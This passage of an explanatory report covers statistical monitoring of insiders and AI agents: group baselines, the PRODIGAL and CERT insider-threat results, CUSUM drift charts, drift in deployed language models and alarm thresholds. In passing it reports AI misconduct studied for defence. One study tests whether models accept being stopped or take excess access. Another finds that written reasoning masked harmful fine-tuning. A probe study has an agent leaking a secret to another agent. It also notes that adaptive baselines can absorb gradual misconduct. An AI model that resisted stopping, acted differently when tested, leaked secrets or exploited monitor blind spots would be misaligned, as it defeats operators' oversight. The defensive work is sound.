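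The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) helped to sort the warnings by cause. Warnings caused by the wrong template came at a nearly constant rate of about 46 per run, with a coefficient of 0.02. Warnings from comparisons between runs were rare and irregular, with a coefficient of 1.25, and about a quarter of them were serious. A third monitor fired once in every run, but it was reacting to stray files that the test software had added to the document count.

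So far, the proposal has helped to diagnose a broken system but has not yet detected errors, let alone misconduct, in a working one. The test also ran each set of documents only once, so its results can't distinguish differences between companies from the agent's own inconsistency. Giving the agent the same task several times, as Rabanser and colleagues did, would separate the two.

### Patterns that appear only in a group

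A group of agents can behave abnormally even when each agent looks normal on its own. Suppose 500 agents each read an average of 20 customer records a day, with a standard deviation of 5, and one day each of them reads 22. Each agent's standard score is 0.4, which nobody would investigate. But the group's average varies much less than any one agent's count. If the agents vary independently, the standard deviation of the group's average is 5/√500, or 0.22, so its standard score that day is 8.9.

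Agents that run on the same model seldom vary independently, because a change in the model or the workload affects them all. With a correlation of just 0.1 between any two agents, the standard deviation of the group average rises to about 1.6 and the score falls to 1.3. A team should therefore calculate that standard deviation from the group's past averages. It also needs to choose which group measure to track. If each agent reads a different part of the customer database, the number of distinct records the group reads is more revealing than the average per agent.

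PRODIGAL applied a group baseline to staff. One of its detectors looked for an "ambitious leader", an employee who recruits colleagues to steal different parts of a company's intellectual property and start a rival. For each employee, the program added up the file activity of that person and everyone they exchanged instant messages with, then converted the totals to ratios so that it could compare large and small circles of contacts. It then scored only people whose share of activity in certain file categories fitted the profile of a leader.

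### PRODIGAL's results on real staff records

The PRODIGAL records covered about 5,500 people at an undisclosed organisation, with about 1,000 actions per person per day. A team led by CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, modelled the simulated misconduct on known cases. The researchers received the answers only after submitting their results. The misconduct involved 13 people on 98 person-days (one person's activity on one day) in September 2012, and 6 people on 44 person-days in October.

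The method with the highest AUC for single days learned to distinguish real days from artificial ones, which it generated by drawing each signal independently. A real day that resembled an artificial one had an unusual combination of signals. When the method used each person's own past as the reference point, its AUC was 0.970 in September and 0.979 in October. Many weak signals contributed to this result. Removing the 29 of 83 signals that varied least across all employees lowered the AUC from 0.970 to 0.793.

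Those AUCs overstate how useful the method would be to an analyst. In September it put only 2 of the 98 malicious days among its 50 highest scores. The ambitious-leader detector had a much lower AUC, 0.806, but put 9 in its top 50. It ranked some malicious days very high and missed others that did not fit its pattern. An analyst who can read only 50 cases would do better with that detector if the misconduct is of the kind it is designed to detect.

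*Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) extended the work to 16 months and 54 inserted cases based on 28 scenarios. The best single detector changed from month to month. Isolation forests had the highest AUC in three months, and other methods did in the rest. Because the best detector can't be known in advance, the researchers combined the detectors' scores automatically. The combination had a monthly AUC between 0.75 and 0.93, on average within about 5% of the best single detector. It also usually beat detectors designed for a particular kind of misconduct, which is a good reason not to rely on a single idea of how insiders misbehave.

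In October 2012, two groups of three people each conspired in misconduct. The misconduct made up about 0.5% of each person's activity that month, and they communicated little. The best detector still ranked a day of one member's activity 17th for one group and 13th for the other, out of about 150,000 days. An analyst working down the list would have found a lead to each group within the first 17 entries, and could then have looked for the other members among that person's contacts.

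PRODIGAL is stronger evidence than any fully simulated test because its detectors had to find misconduct amid the messy work of real people. But the misconduct was simulated and lasted at most a month, so the study did not test cases like Ding's. Nobody knew whether any of the real employees were guilty, so Goldberg and colleagues could not measure true precision or recall.

### Results on synthetic records

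Most research on detecting insiders uses the CERT data, which are entirely artificial. Glasser and Lindauer (2013) describe in *Bridging the Gap* how they made the data for the DARPA programme that also funded PRODIGAL. Their software simulates 500 days of computer logs at an imaginary organisation. It gives employees friendships, interests, personalities and levels of job satisfaction, and links these to behaviour. After layoffs, for example, an employee's satisfaction drops, he becomes less punctual, and he uploads documents to an outside storage service.

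The most popular version, r4.2, covers 1,000 employees and nearly 33 million activities, according to *Insight-LLM* (2025). Only 7,316 activities, or about 0.02%, are malicious, and they belong to 70 employees. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports a per-person precision of 0.576 and recall of 0.814 on this version. If the test included all 70 insiders, the framework found 57 of them and wrongly flagged 42 other employees. Combining different kinds of evidence before raising an alarm cut false positives from about 80 a day to about 6.

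Some evaluations give the detector information that a firm would not have. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) used a later CERT version but chose the months of data according to when the known insiders were active. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes two similar problems in intrusion detection. Researchers who split records at random let the detector train on events that happened after those it is tested on, and those who set thresholds on the test data tune the detector to the same data used to score it. *Insight-LLM* avoids the random-split problem by training on data from 2010 and testing on data from 2011.

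A detector's good test result may also reflect who someone is more than what they did. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, trained a language model on written summaries of ordinary working days in r4.2. The model's anomaly score for a day was how badly it predicted that day's text, which included the employee's position and personality as well as their actions. When Angdembay compared each insider's malicious days only with the same person's normal days, the AUC was 0.684. Scoring only the predictions about behaviour raised it to 0.851. The usual test barely measures how well a model separates one person's malicious and normal days, because 99.5% of its comparisons are between days of different people.

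The artificial data are also too easy. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chimera*, used AI agents to play the employees of three small organisations and recorded their activity. Four existing detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.96 on CERT data and 0.69 to 0.82 on the new records. (The paper's summary gives higher averages, 0.99 and 0.83, which do not match its detailed results.) When trained on CERT data and tested on the new records, the detectors scored only 0.46 to 0.47, and three of the four flagged everything.

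Yu and colleagues also asked five experts to rate how realistic samples of the logs looked. CERT averaged 1.78 out of 5, against 4.20 for the new data and 4.25 for records of real students in a security competition. The experts mainly objected to CERT's meaningless text, which matters less for a baseline built on counts and times. The researchers found CERT's daily pattern of activity fairly normal. The new data is also artificial, so it is better evidence that detectors transfer badly than that any detector would work in a real company.

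Glasser and Lindauer acknowledged these limits. They had no comparable real data, so they chose most of the simulation's settings by judgement, and the result was cleaner than the real records the programme later used. In their view, synthetic data can confirm that a detector finds, say, the heaviest users of USB drives, but cannot establish that such people are more likely to be thieves. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a newer benchmark, uses ordinary code to fix the facts of each simulated event and language models only to write the text, so its records never contradict one another. That makes the answers reliable, but a detector also has to handle the contradictions found in real logs.

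Simulated staff may also resemble one another too closely, which makes any departure easier to see. Canale measured how unequally activity was spread among people, on a scale from 0 (even) to 1 (all from one person). His simulated staff scored 0.05, while the real and reference data sets scored 0.25 to 0.70. He also tried his detectors on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which specialists had staged attacks. With a limit of ten false positives a day, the detectors found the attackers' activity only once. The laboratory's data had only one kind of log, while his simulation had 35, so missing signals may explain part of the failure.

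## Detecting gradual change in behaviour

A baseline lets the security team score a single day, but behaviour can drift without any one day looking unusual. Suppose an employee at the example firm has downloaded 40 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and her average then rises to 50 and stays there. If the team flags standard scores beyond 3 in either direction, it flags only days with more than 70 downloads or fewer than 10. At the new level she exceeds 70 on about one day in 44, so the first alarm takes nearly nine working weeks on average, and it looks like the result of a single busy day.

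Walter Shewhart introduced this single-day test, the *three-sigma chart*, for factory quality control in the 1920s. Halme and Koivunen (2026) write in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that it is slow to detect small changes because it uses only the latest observation. Sixty downloads in a day is much stronger evidence of a change after two weeks of daily counts in the fifties than after two weeks in the forties, but the chart treats both cases the same.

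### Adding up small deviations

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method that keeps a running total of the deviations, the *cumulative sum* or CUSUM. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university course, builds it up from a plain sum. Adding each day's deviation from the baseline does not work by itself, because random deviations accumulate and the sum wanders away from zero even when nothing has changed. The method therefore subtracts a small allowance, k, every day, which pulls the total down in normal times. It also resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, so that a quiet month cannot cancel out a later rise:

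S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

S(t) is the total on day t, and z(t) is that day's standard score. The team gets an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, h, and 5 is a common choice for h. The best value of k is half the shift the team wants to detect. In this invented record, the employee's average rises from 40 to 50 downloads on day 5. That rise is one standard deviation, so k is 0.5.

| Day | Downloads | z | z − 0.5 | S |
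|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 36 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 47 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 34 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 52 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 44 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 58 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 47 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 61 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 39 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 3.1 |
| 11 | 55 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 12 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| 13 | 46 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4.7 |
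| 14 | 57 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 5.9 (alarm) |

No day comes near 70 downloads, yet the total passes 5 on the tenth day at the new level. Ten days is typical because the average score after the change is 1, so the total grows by about 0.5 a day. Bourazas estimates that the change happened on the day after the total was last zero, which here is day 5. An investigator can then ask what happened in the employee's work around that day.

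A second total, with the signs reversed, detects falls, and most users run the two together as a *two-sided* chart. Signals that are usually zero, such as refused actions, need a version for counts, which adds each day's raw count to the total and subtracts an allowance of (b − a) / (ln b − ln a), where a is the normal daily average and b is the average the team wants to detect. For a rise from 0.5 refusals a day to 1.5, the allowance is 0.91.

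### Speed against false alarms

JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide from a statistical software maker, compares the two charts. On average, a two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 takes 10.4 days to detect a shift of one standard deviation and gives a false alarm every 465 days. The three-sigma chart takes 44 days and gives a false alarm every 370 days. The CUSUM is faster for shifts up to about 2.5 standard deviations. Above that, the three-sigma chart is faster because a very large jump triggers it at once. It makes sense to run both, so that an alert about an employee who suddenly copies a whole database does not have to wait for the CUSUM's total to build up.

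With one false alarm per person every 465 days on average, the example firm's 2,000 staff would produce about four false alarms a day. The CUSUM run lengths in this table come from the *XCHART Statement* page of the manual for SAS statistical software.

| Chart | Days to detect the rise | Days between false alarms for one person | False alarms a day among 2,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 8.4 | 168 | 11.9 |
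| CUSUM, h = 5 | 10.4 | 465 | 4.3 |
| CUSUM, h = 6 | 12.4 | 1,277 | 1.6 |
| Three-sigma | 44.0 | 370 | 5.4 |

Each extra two days of delay removes nearly two-thirds of the false alarms. The firm could also watch only for rises, which would leave about two false alarms a day at h = 5. But these figures cover one signal per person, and ten independent signals would produce ten times as many false alarms.

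No formula avoids this trade-off. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, judged methods by their worst-case delay, when the change comes at the least convenient moment after the most misleading history. He proved that the delay must grow with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the reason in terms of evidence. Each observation after the change supplies a certain amount of evidence on average, and the rarer the team wants false alarms to be, the more evidence it has to collect first:

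minimum delay ≈ ln(time between false alarms) / evidence per observation

For a shift of d standard deviations in a signal that follows a bell curve, the evidence per observation is d²/2. The rise in downloads is one standard deviation, so it provides 0.5 units of evidence a day, and making false alarms ten times rarer adds at least ln 10 / 0.5, or 4.6 days, to the detection time. For a rise half as large, the same change adds at least 18 days. The formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare, but it predicts the CUSUM rows in the table well. Raising h from 4 to 6 makes false alarms 7.6 times rarer, which should add 4.1 days and actually adds 4.0.

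Lorden also showed that the CUSUM comes close to this limit when false alarms are rare, and in 1986 George Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard. A firm using the CUSUM can therefore detect changes faster at the same false-alarm rate only by finding a more informative signal. Some signals are far more informative than download counts. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* estimates that 33 measurements taken as a language model writes supply about 3.5 units of evidence per token on whether it has started to make things up.

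The optimality proof assumes that days are independent and that the team knows how the signal behaves before and after the change. Real work violates the first assumption, because a busy project lasts for days or weeks. In an example from Bourazas, a one-sided chart designed to produce a false alarm every 200 days produced one every 38 days when half of each day's deviation carried over into the next. A similar increase would raise the example firm's false alarms from four a day to more than twenty. The usual remedy is to predict each day from the days before it and run the CUSUM on the prediction errors.

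### Comparing whole distributions

Some changes leave the daily average where it was. An employee may still download 40 files a day but do more of it at night. To find such a change, a team can compare how the activity is spread over categories now with how it was spread in a reference period. Banks do this routinely, to check whether today's loan applicants still resemble the customers on whom they built a credit model. Their usual measure is the *population stability index* (PSI):

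PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the share of activity in category j during the reference period and Pⱼ is its share now.

| Time of day | Reference share | Recent share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 45% | 42% | 0.002 |
| Afternoon | 45% | 42% | 0.002 |
| Evening | 8% | 8% | 0 |
| Night | 2% | 8% | 0.083 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.087 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. This rule would not flag the employee, even though her night downloads have quadrupled. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) criticises such fixed limits because they ignore the number of records and categories. The index also becomes infinite if a category was empty in the reference period. This is awkward for security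 work, where the team may particularly want to know about somebody's first night download.

The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* adds up the shares in each period, category by category, and takes the largest gap between the two running totals. In the reference period, the employee had done 90% of her downloads by the end of the afternoon. Recently the figure was 84%, so the gap is 6 percentage points. The test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. With enough records, it flags trivial changes. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 bank customers moves from 50% to 50.5%, and the test gives a probability of 0.15%. A firm with ten million file records a day would find "significant" changes all the time. The test also needs categories with a natural order, so it suits hours of the day but not the names of an agent's tools,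 whereas the PSI works for both.

With large samples, it is better to measure how large a change is than how certain it is that a change occurred. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe one measure that uses the largest proportional change in any category. For this employee, that is a 300% change in night downloads. In a small category, a few records can produce a large proportional change, so a team would want a minimum number of records before trusting the measure.

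All these comparisons require somebody to choose the two periods. A short recent period contains few records, and a long one mixes behaviour from before and after the change. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, which sets the length automatically. It keeps a window of recent records and repeatedly splits it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older records. Otherwise the window grows. The paper proves limits on the method's rates of false positives and false negatives. However, ADWIN adopts the new behaviour as normal as soon as it detects a change, which helps keep forecasts accurate but is risky when monitoring for misconduct.

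### When to update the baseline

Any baseline that updates itself has this problem. Suppose the firm compares the employee with her average over the previous 20 working days. After ten days at the new level, that average is 45, and after twenty it is 50. Ignoring daily noise, her CUSUM total would climb to about 2.8 and then fall without reaching 5. The baseline would adjust to the change before the chart could detect it, whether the cause was a new project or theft.

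A baseline that never updates becomes outdated instead. If the employee has simply taken on more work, the chart will raise an alarm about every ten working days, or 24 times a year, for as long as she keeps the job. Reviewers will learn to dismiss alarms about her, including any that point to a real problem.

The safest approach is for the team to update the baseline manually, and only after somebody has explained the change. In the worked example, the employee's manager might confirm that she joined a new project on day 5, and the team would then build a new baseline from that day. If nobody can explain the rise, the team keeps the old baseline and escalates the case. Reviewing each change takes staff time, so the firm can let documented events such as a transfer or promotion trigger the update, provided the employee cannot enter the event herself.

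Firms can also keep two baselines: an adaptive one for daily alarms and a frozen reference, like the sample a bank used to build its credit model. Comparing the two every few months shows how far somebody's behaviour has moved in total, even if each step was small. Leaving the latest few weeks out of the adaptive baseline also helps, because recent behaviour then isn't judged against itself. Comparison with peer groups and written roles provides a further check. All of these methods still depend on the quality of the explanations for changes, because the fixed baseline in effect becomes adaptive if a manager approves every change without looking.

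### Why an agent's behaviour changes

When an employee's behaviour drifts, the team asks the employee or a manager why. For an agent, the team mainly checks the model, instructions, tools and workload.

An AI agent's behaviour can change when the provider retrains the model or compresses it to save money. The servers running the model can also alter its behaviour, even if the model stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's responses in 2025. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but they went undetected for weeks.

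Instructions can change without the user's knowledge. In three incidents in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with modified standing instructions, which the company blamed on rogue employees or a bad update. Changes to tools can also cause trouble, even when they look harmless to a person. Rabanser and colleagues test for this by reordering the fields in a tool's reply, altering date formats or renaming parameters, and measuring how much of its accuracy an agent keeps. The most innocent cause of changed behaviour is workload, such as the quarter-end rush in accounting.

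A team can separate the causes of a gradual change in behaviour by keeping most of the system fixed. It saves a set of tasks, the instructions and a working copy of the tools, then swaps in the current versions one at a time.

| What the team runs | What a changed result suggests |
|---|---|
| Saved tasks, saved instructions, saved tools | A change in the model or the provider's servers |
| Saved tasks, current instructions, saved tools | A change in the instructions, if the run with everything saved gave its usual results |
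| Saved tasks, current instructions, current tools | A change in the tools, if the runs with saved tools gave their usual results |

If every run gives its usual results while live behaviour has shifted, the likely cause is the workload, or a kind of work that the saved tasks leave out. The request format has to stay constant as well. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a model's answers from June and August through a channel with unchanged surrounding text, so that differences could be attributed to time. The causes can also interact. A new model may interpret an old instruction differently, in which case both need attention.

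### Fixed test tasks

Running the saved tasks after every known change, and at regular intervals in between, also reveals changes nobody announced. An agent's results vary between identical runs, which makes real changes harder to detect. Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of results with (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. This is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, 0.64 if it passes nine times in ten, and 0 if it passes half the time. They also count how many edits would turn one run's list of actions into another's. Measuring this variation takes many runs. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested two models, with 20 or 30 runs for every combination of model and prompt.

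Small sets of tasks can reveal only large changes. Suppose an agent passes 90% of 100 tasks one month and 80% the next. The standard error of the difference is √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.8 × 0.2/100), or 5 percentage points, so the 10-point drop is only two standard errors. With 400 tasks each month, it would be four. Using the same tasks both months reduces the standard error, because differences in task difficulty cancel out. A team can also track the results with a CUSUM (cumulative sum). If it runs 20 tasks a day and wants to detect a rise in failures from 10% to 20%, it adds each day's failures to a running total and subtracts 2.9.

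Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested for drift in a model's conduct, such as whether it accepts being stopped or takes more access than a task needs. He first compared two samples from an unchanged model, which should show no difference, to learn how much apparent drift was noise. For each of these two tendencies, he wrote 30 questions and worded each in six ways. He treated each question as one independent unit, because six wordings of the same question are not six separate pieces of evidence. The test could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points.

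He then deliberately caused drift by training two small open-weight models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The damage was concentrated in particular tendencies, so a single overall score would have missed it. The more important result came from Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers. With reasoning switched on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training examples were harmful. Its answers became steadily worse as the harmful share grew when reasoning was switched off, in line with readings of its internal activations. Many firms shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so an agent that passed its tests with reasoning on could behave differently after that one setting is changed. Testing with reasoning both on and off roughly doubles the cost but seems worth it.

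These were small models that Kaplan altered deliberately, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial agents. Kaplan also warns that a model may behave differently on questions that look like tests, although in his study the answers to the most test-like questions drifted no less than the others. Fixed tasks can therefore supplement the monitoring of real work but cannot replace it.

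### Drift measured in deployed models

Outside researchers first documented large changes in 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. More recent studies have looked for changes that providers did not announce.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest of them. The team monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each request contained only the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so the team compared averages over several of them. It found 36 changes at six of the providers, at rates between 0.8 and 2.2 a year for each endpoint. A firm whose agents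 rely on five such endpoints should expect several unannounced changes a year.

The method could detect a single step of further training in laboratory tests, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint, against $146 and $332 for two older methods. But it detects any change, including new server software that makes no practical difference, and cannot show how the agent will now behave. It therefore suits the first tier of a layered system, where a cheap hourly check triggers the expensive test tasks. Only about a quarter of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, return the probabilities it needs. For the rest, the 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues uses prompts for which two replies are almost equally likely, so that a slight change in the model shifts how often each one appears. This method needs only the replies, and the team demonstrated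 it on 131 endpoints.

There is less evidence about changes in conduct. Kaplan describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test, but the study did not establish how small a difference its test could reliably measure.

In an example closer to office work, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) checked code written by several Claude models against fixed requirements. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed the safe-encoding check the next, while Sonnet 4.5's output stayed stable. The paper suggests a silent change in the infrastructure, but ordinary variation between runs could explain a single failure just as well. Comparing versions revealed clearer problems. On one task Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript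 when the requirement was Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in data that nobody had requested. These faults aren't misconduct, but they could break the software that receives the output and cause a run of errors, which a monitor might then report as suspicious behaviour by the agent.

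## Setting alarm thresholds when misconduct is rare

Baselines and drift charts give each person or agent a score, and the security team must decide how high a score has to be before anyone looks into it. Because misconduct is rare, most alarms will be false at almost any practical threshold. Whether that is a problem depends on what the firm does after an alarm.

### How precision depends on the base rate

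Suppose that 2 of the example firm's 2,000 employees misuse their access in a given month. A monitor checks everyone, with a recall r of 90% and a false positive rate f of 1%. If b is the base rate, a randomly chosen employee is guilty and flagged with probability b × r, and innocent and flagged with probability (1 − b) × f. Precision is the guilty share of everyone flagged, which gives a form of Bayes' theorem:

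precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

In this example, the probability that a flagged employee is guilty is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 8.3%. On average, the monitor flags 1.8 guilty employees and 20 innocent ones.

Better recall would hardly change this. A monitor that caught every guilty employee would have a precision of 9.1%, while one that kept the 90% recall and cut the false positive rate to 0.1% would reach 47%. An alarm is strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds of guilt by r / f, which is 90 here. But the starting odds are very low, at 1 to 999, so an alarm raises them only to 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11.

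People commit the *base-rate fallacy* when they judge evidence of an event without considering how common the event is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argued that this fallacy had led researchers to underestimate how hard it is to detect intruders. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even if a detector flagged all 20, it would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the security officer to stop caring about alarms long before the share fell that low. He also examined published results for anomaly detectors and found that their false positive rates were at least ten times too high.

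Axelsson's arithmetic is sound, but his claim about the security officer was partly a guess. Nobody had tested how many false alarms security staff tolerate, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. He also assumed that an intrusion leaves only ten records, though he acknowledged that someone using a stolen account might leave many more. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that researchers still lacked a clear idea of what counts as a low false alarm rate.

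### Why a low-precision alarm can still be useful

In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) argued that a firm should weigh the cost of missed intrusions against the cost of false alarms instead of demanding a particular precision. Their example was a simulated Air Force network with 43 attempted intrusions among 660,000 sessions in a day, and they assumed that missing an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. Under that assumption, the best setting of one detector would catch 31 of the 43 intrusions (72%) and raise 99 false alarms (15 per 100,000 harmless sessions). Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, would be 24%.

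If a false alarm counts as one unit of loss, the 99 false alarms add 99 units and the 12 missed intrusions add about 6,000. Ignoring every alarm would bring the loss to 21,500. Responding is clearly better, although three in four alarms are false. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports a similar view from experience. Its model for spotting malicious commands raised far more false alarms than expected, but the paper still favours having analysts sift through them over risking missed attacks.

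This reply works only if the next step takes little time and does little harm to the person flagged. If an analyst spends half an hour checking existing logs for each of the 22 employees, the firm has a good chance of finding both offenders with 11 hours of work. If it suspends all 22 accounts instead, it punishes 20 innocent people. A firm can also wait before acting on a signal, and *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes calculating how long. Waiting could allow more evidence to arrive, but it also gives an intruder more time.

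### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces both false alarms and recall. To see by how much, suppose innocent employees' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and guilty employees' scores follow one with a mean of 3.6, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives the rates used above.

| Threshold | Innocent people flagged | Guilty people flagged, out of 2 | Recall | Precision |
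|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 100 | 1.95 | 98% | 1.9% |
| 2.33 | 20 | 1.8 | 90% | 8.3% |
| 3.09 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% | 41% |
| 3.72 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 46% | 82% |

When the threshold is already high, raising it further misses far more guilty people for each innocent person spared. Raising it from 1.64 to 2.33 spares 80 innocent people and misses an average of 0.15 more guilty ones, while raising it from 3.09 to 3.72 spares fewer than two innocent people and misses an average of about 0.5 more guilty ones.

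*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) measured the same trade-off for an AI agent. The agent's operator had told it never to share a secret, such as an access token, and another agent kept asking for it. An activation probe scored each of the first agent's steps before it wrote anything. With a lenient threshold, the probe caught 31 of the 38 steps that leaked the secret and flagged 5.5% of the steps in sessions where the agent never gave in. With a strict threshold, it flagged 0.1% of those steps but caught only 8 of the 38 leaks.

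At the lenient threshold, precision (the share of flagged steps that were real leaks) was 24%. But about 2% of all the steps in the test were leaks, far more than a firm should expect. If one step in 10,000 leaked a secret, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of only 0.15%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids precision and the F1 score because both depend on how many harmful cases a benchmark's designers include, so neither is a good guide to real use.

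A false positive rate must also specify what it applies to, such as a month or a single step. If the staff monitor's 1% applies to each month and the months are independent, it will flag about 11% of innocent employees (227 people) at least once in a year. In Raghav's sessions without a leak, the probe typically scored 23 steps. A 5% rate at each step would flag 69% of such sessions if the errors were independent. The probe flagged 59%, because its false alarms clustered in the same sessions. The lenient threshold is therefore reasonable for sending single steps to a reviewer, but a firm that used it to shut down agents would stop most of the harmless ones.

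Thresholds can also perform worse on new data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports that two monitors with thresholds set to flag 10% of harmless cases flagged 18.7% and 20.0% in the test. One precaution is to collect enough harmless cases before choosing a threshold. If a threshold would flag a share f of harmless cases, the chance that m independent harmless cases all stay below it is (1 − f)ᵐ. A team that sets its threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases can therefore be 95% confident that the share of harmless cases it flags is at most f if (1 − f)ᵐ is no more than 0.05. This takes 59 cases for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With one score per person, a month of records on 2,000 employees is not enough to confirm a rate of 0.1%. The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble past ones.

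### When a review is worth its cost

A team can derive the right threshold from the costs. Suppose a review costs C whatever it finds, and averts a loss of L if the case is harmful. If the probability of harm is p, the review averts p × L on average, so it is worth doing when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

L is usually smaller than the total damage, because a reviewer may miss the problem or find it too late.

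The right threshold for an alarm is often a probability of misconduct far below 50%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. Standard software does not account for the costs of wrong decisions unless someone supplies them. The widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn applies a default threshold of 0.5, which its documentation describes as most likely not optimal.

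Under the rule, the example firm needs different thresholds for different roles. The figures here are invented.

| Case | Cost of review | Loss the review would avert | Review if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payroll clerk's changes this month | $100 | $10,000 | 1% |
| A database administrator's activity this month | $250 | $500,000 | 0.05% |
| An agent's command on the live production system | $10 | $50,000 | 0.02% |

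The clerk could divert some wages, but the firm might recover part of the money. The administrator could copy every customer record, which justifies paying more for a specialist reviewer. The agent's command might destroy a live database, and a person can check it in a few minutes before it runs. A 0.3% probability of harm would therefore justify reviewing the administrator or the agent, but not the clerk.

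The firm's average base rate, 0.1%, is above the administrator's threshold. If administrators misuse their access as often as other staff, the firm should review all of them every month, even without an alarm. Cheaper reviews also lower the threshold. If a reviewer model could check the agent's command as well as a person for 10 cents, the threshold would fall to one in 500,000, which is a major reason to add an automated tier before the human one.

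The rule applies to each person's probability of guilt, whereas precision is an average over everyone flagged. In the bell-curve example, 8.3% of the people above the 2.33 threshold are guilty, but someone just above it has only a 0.7% probability of guilt. If the payroll clerk's costs applied to everyone, that person would not be worth reviewing, and the right threshold would be 2.45, which would flag about 16 people instead of 22.

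If the next step would hurt an innocent person, the firm should count that harm, H, as well. The condition becomes p × L > C + (1 − p) × H, which gives

p > (C + H) / (L + H)

Suppose a formal interview with the clerk costs $200 and the firm puts the cost of a wrongly accused employee's distress and lost trust at $5,000. With L still at $10,000, the threshold rises from 1% to 35%. An alarm with 8% precision would justify reading the clerk's logs but not interviewing him. Doctors face the same choice. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives one probability above which a doctor should order a test and a higher one above which the doctor should treat the patient without testing.

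Thresholds can also reflect the harm from each type of error less directly, through weights on error rates. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind chose thresholds for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate because real attacks are very rare. Since the weights apply to rates, a single missed attack can still count for more than a single false alarm. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, there would be 9,999 harmless requests for each attack, and the weights would imply that a missed attack is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

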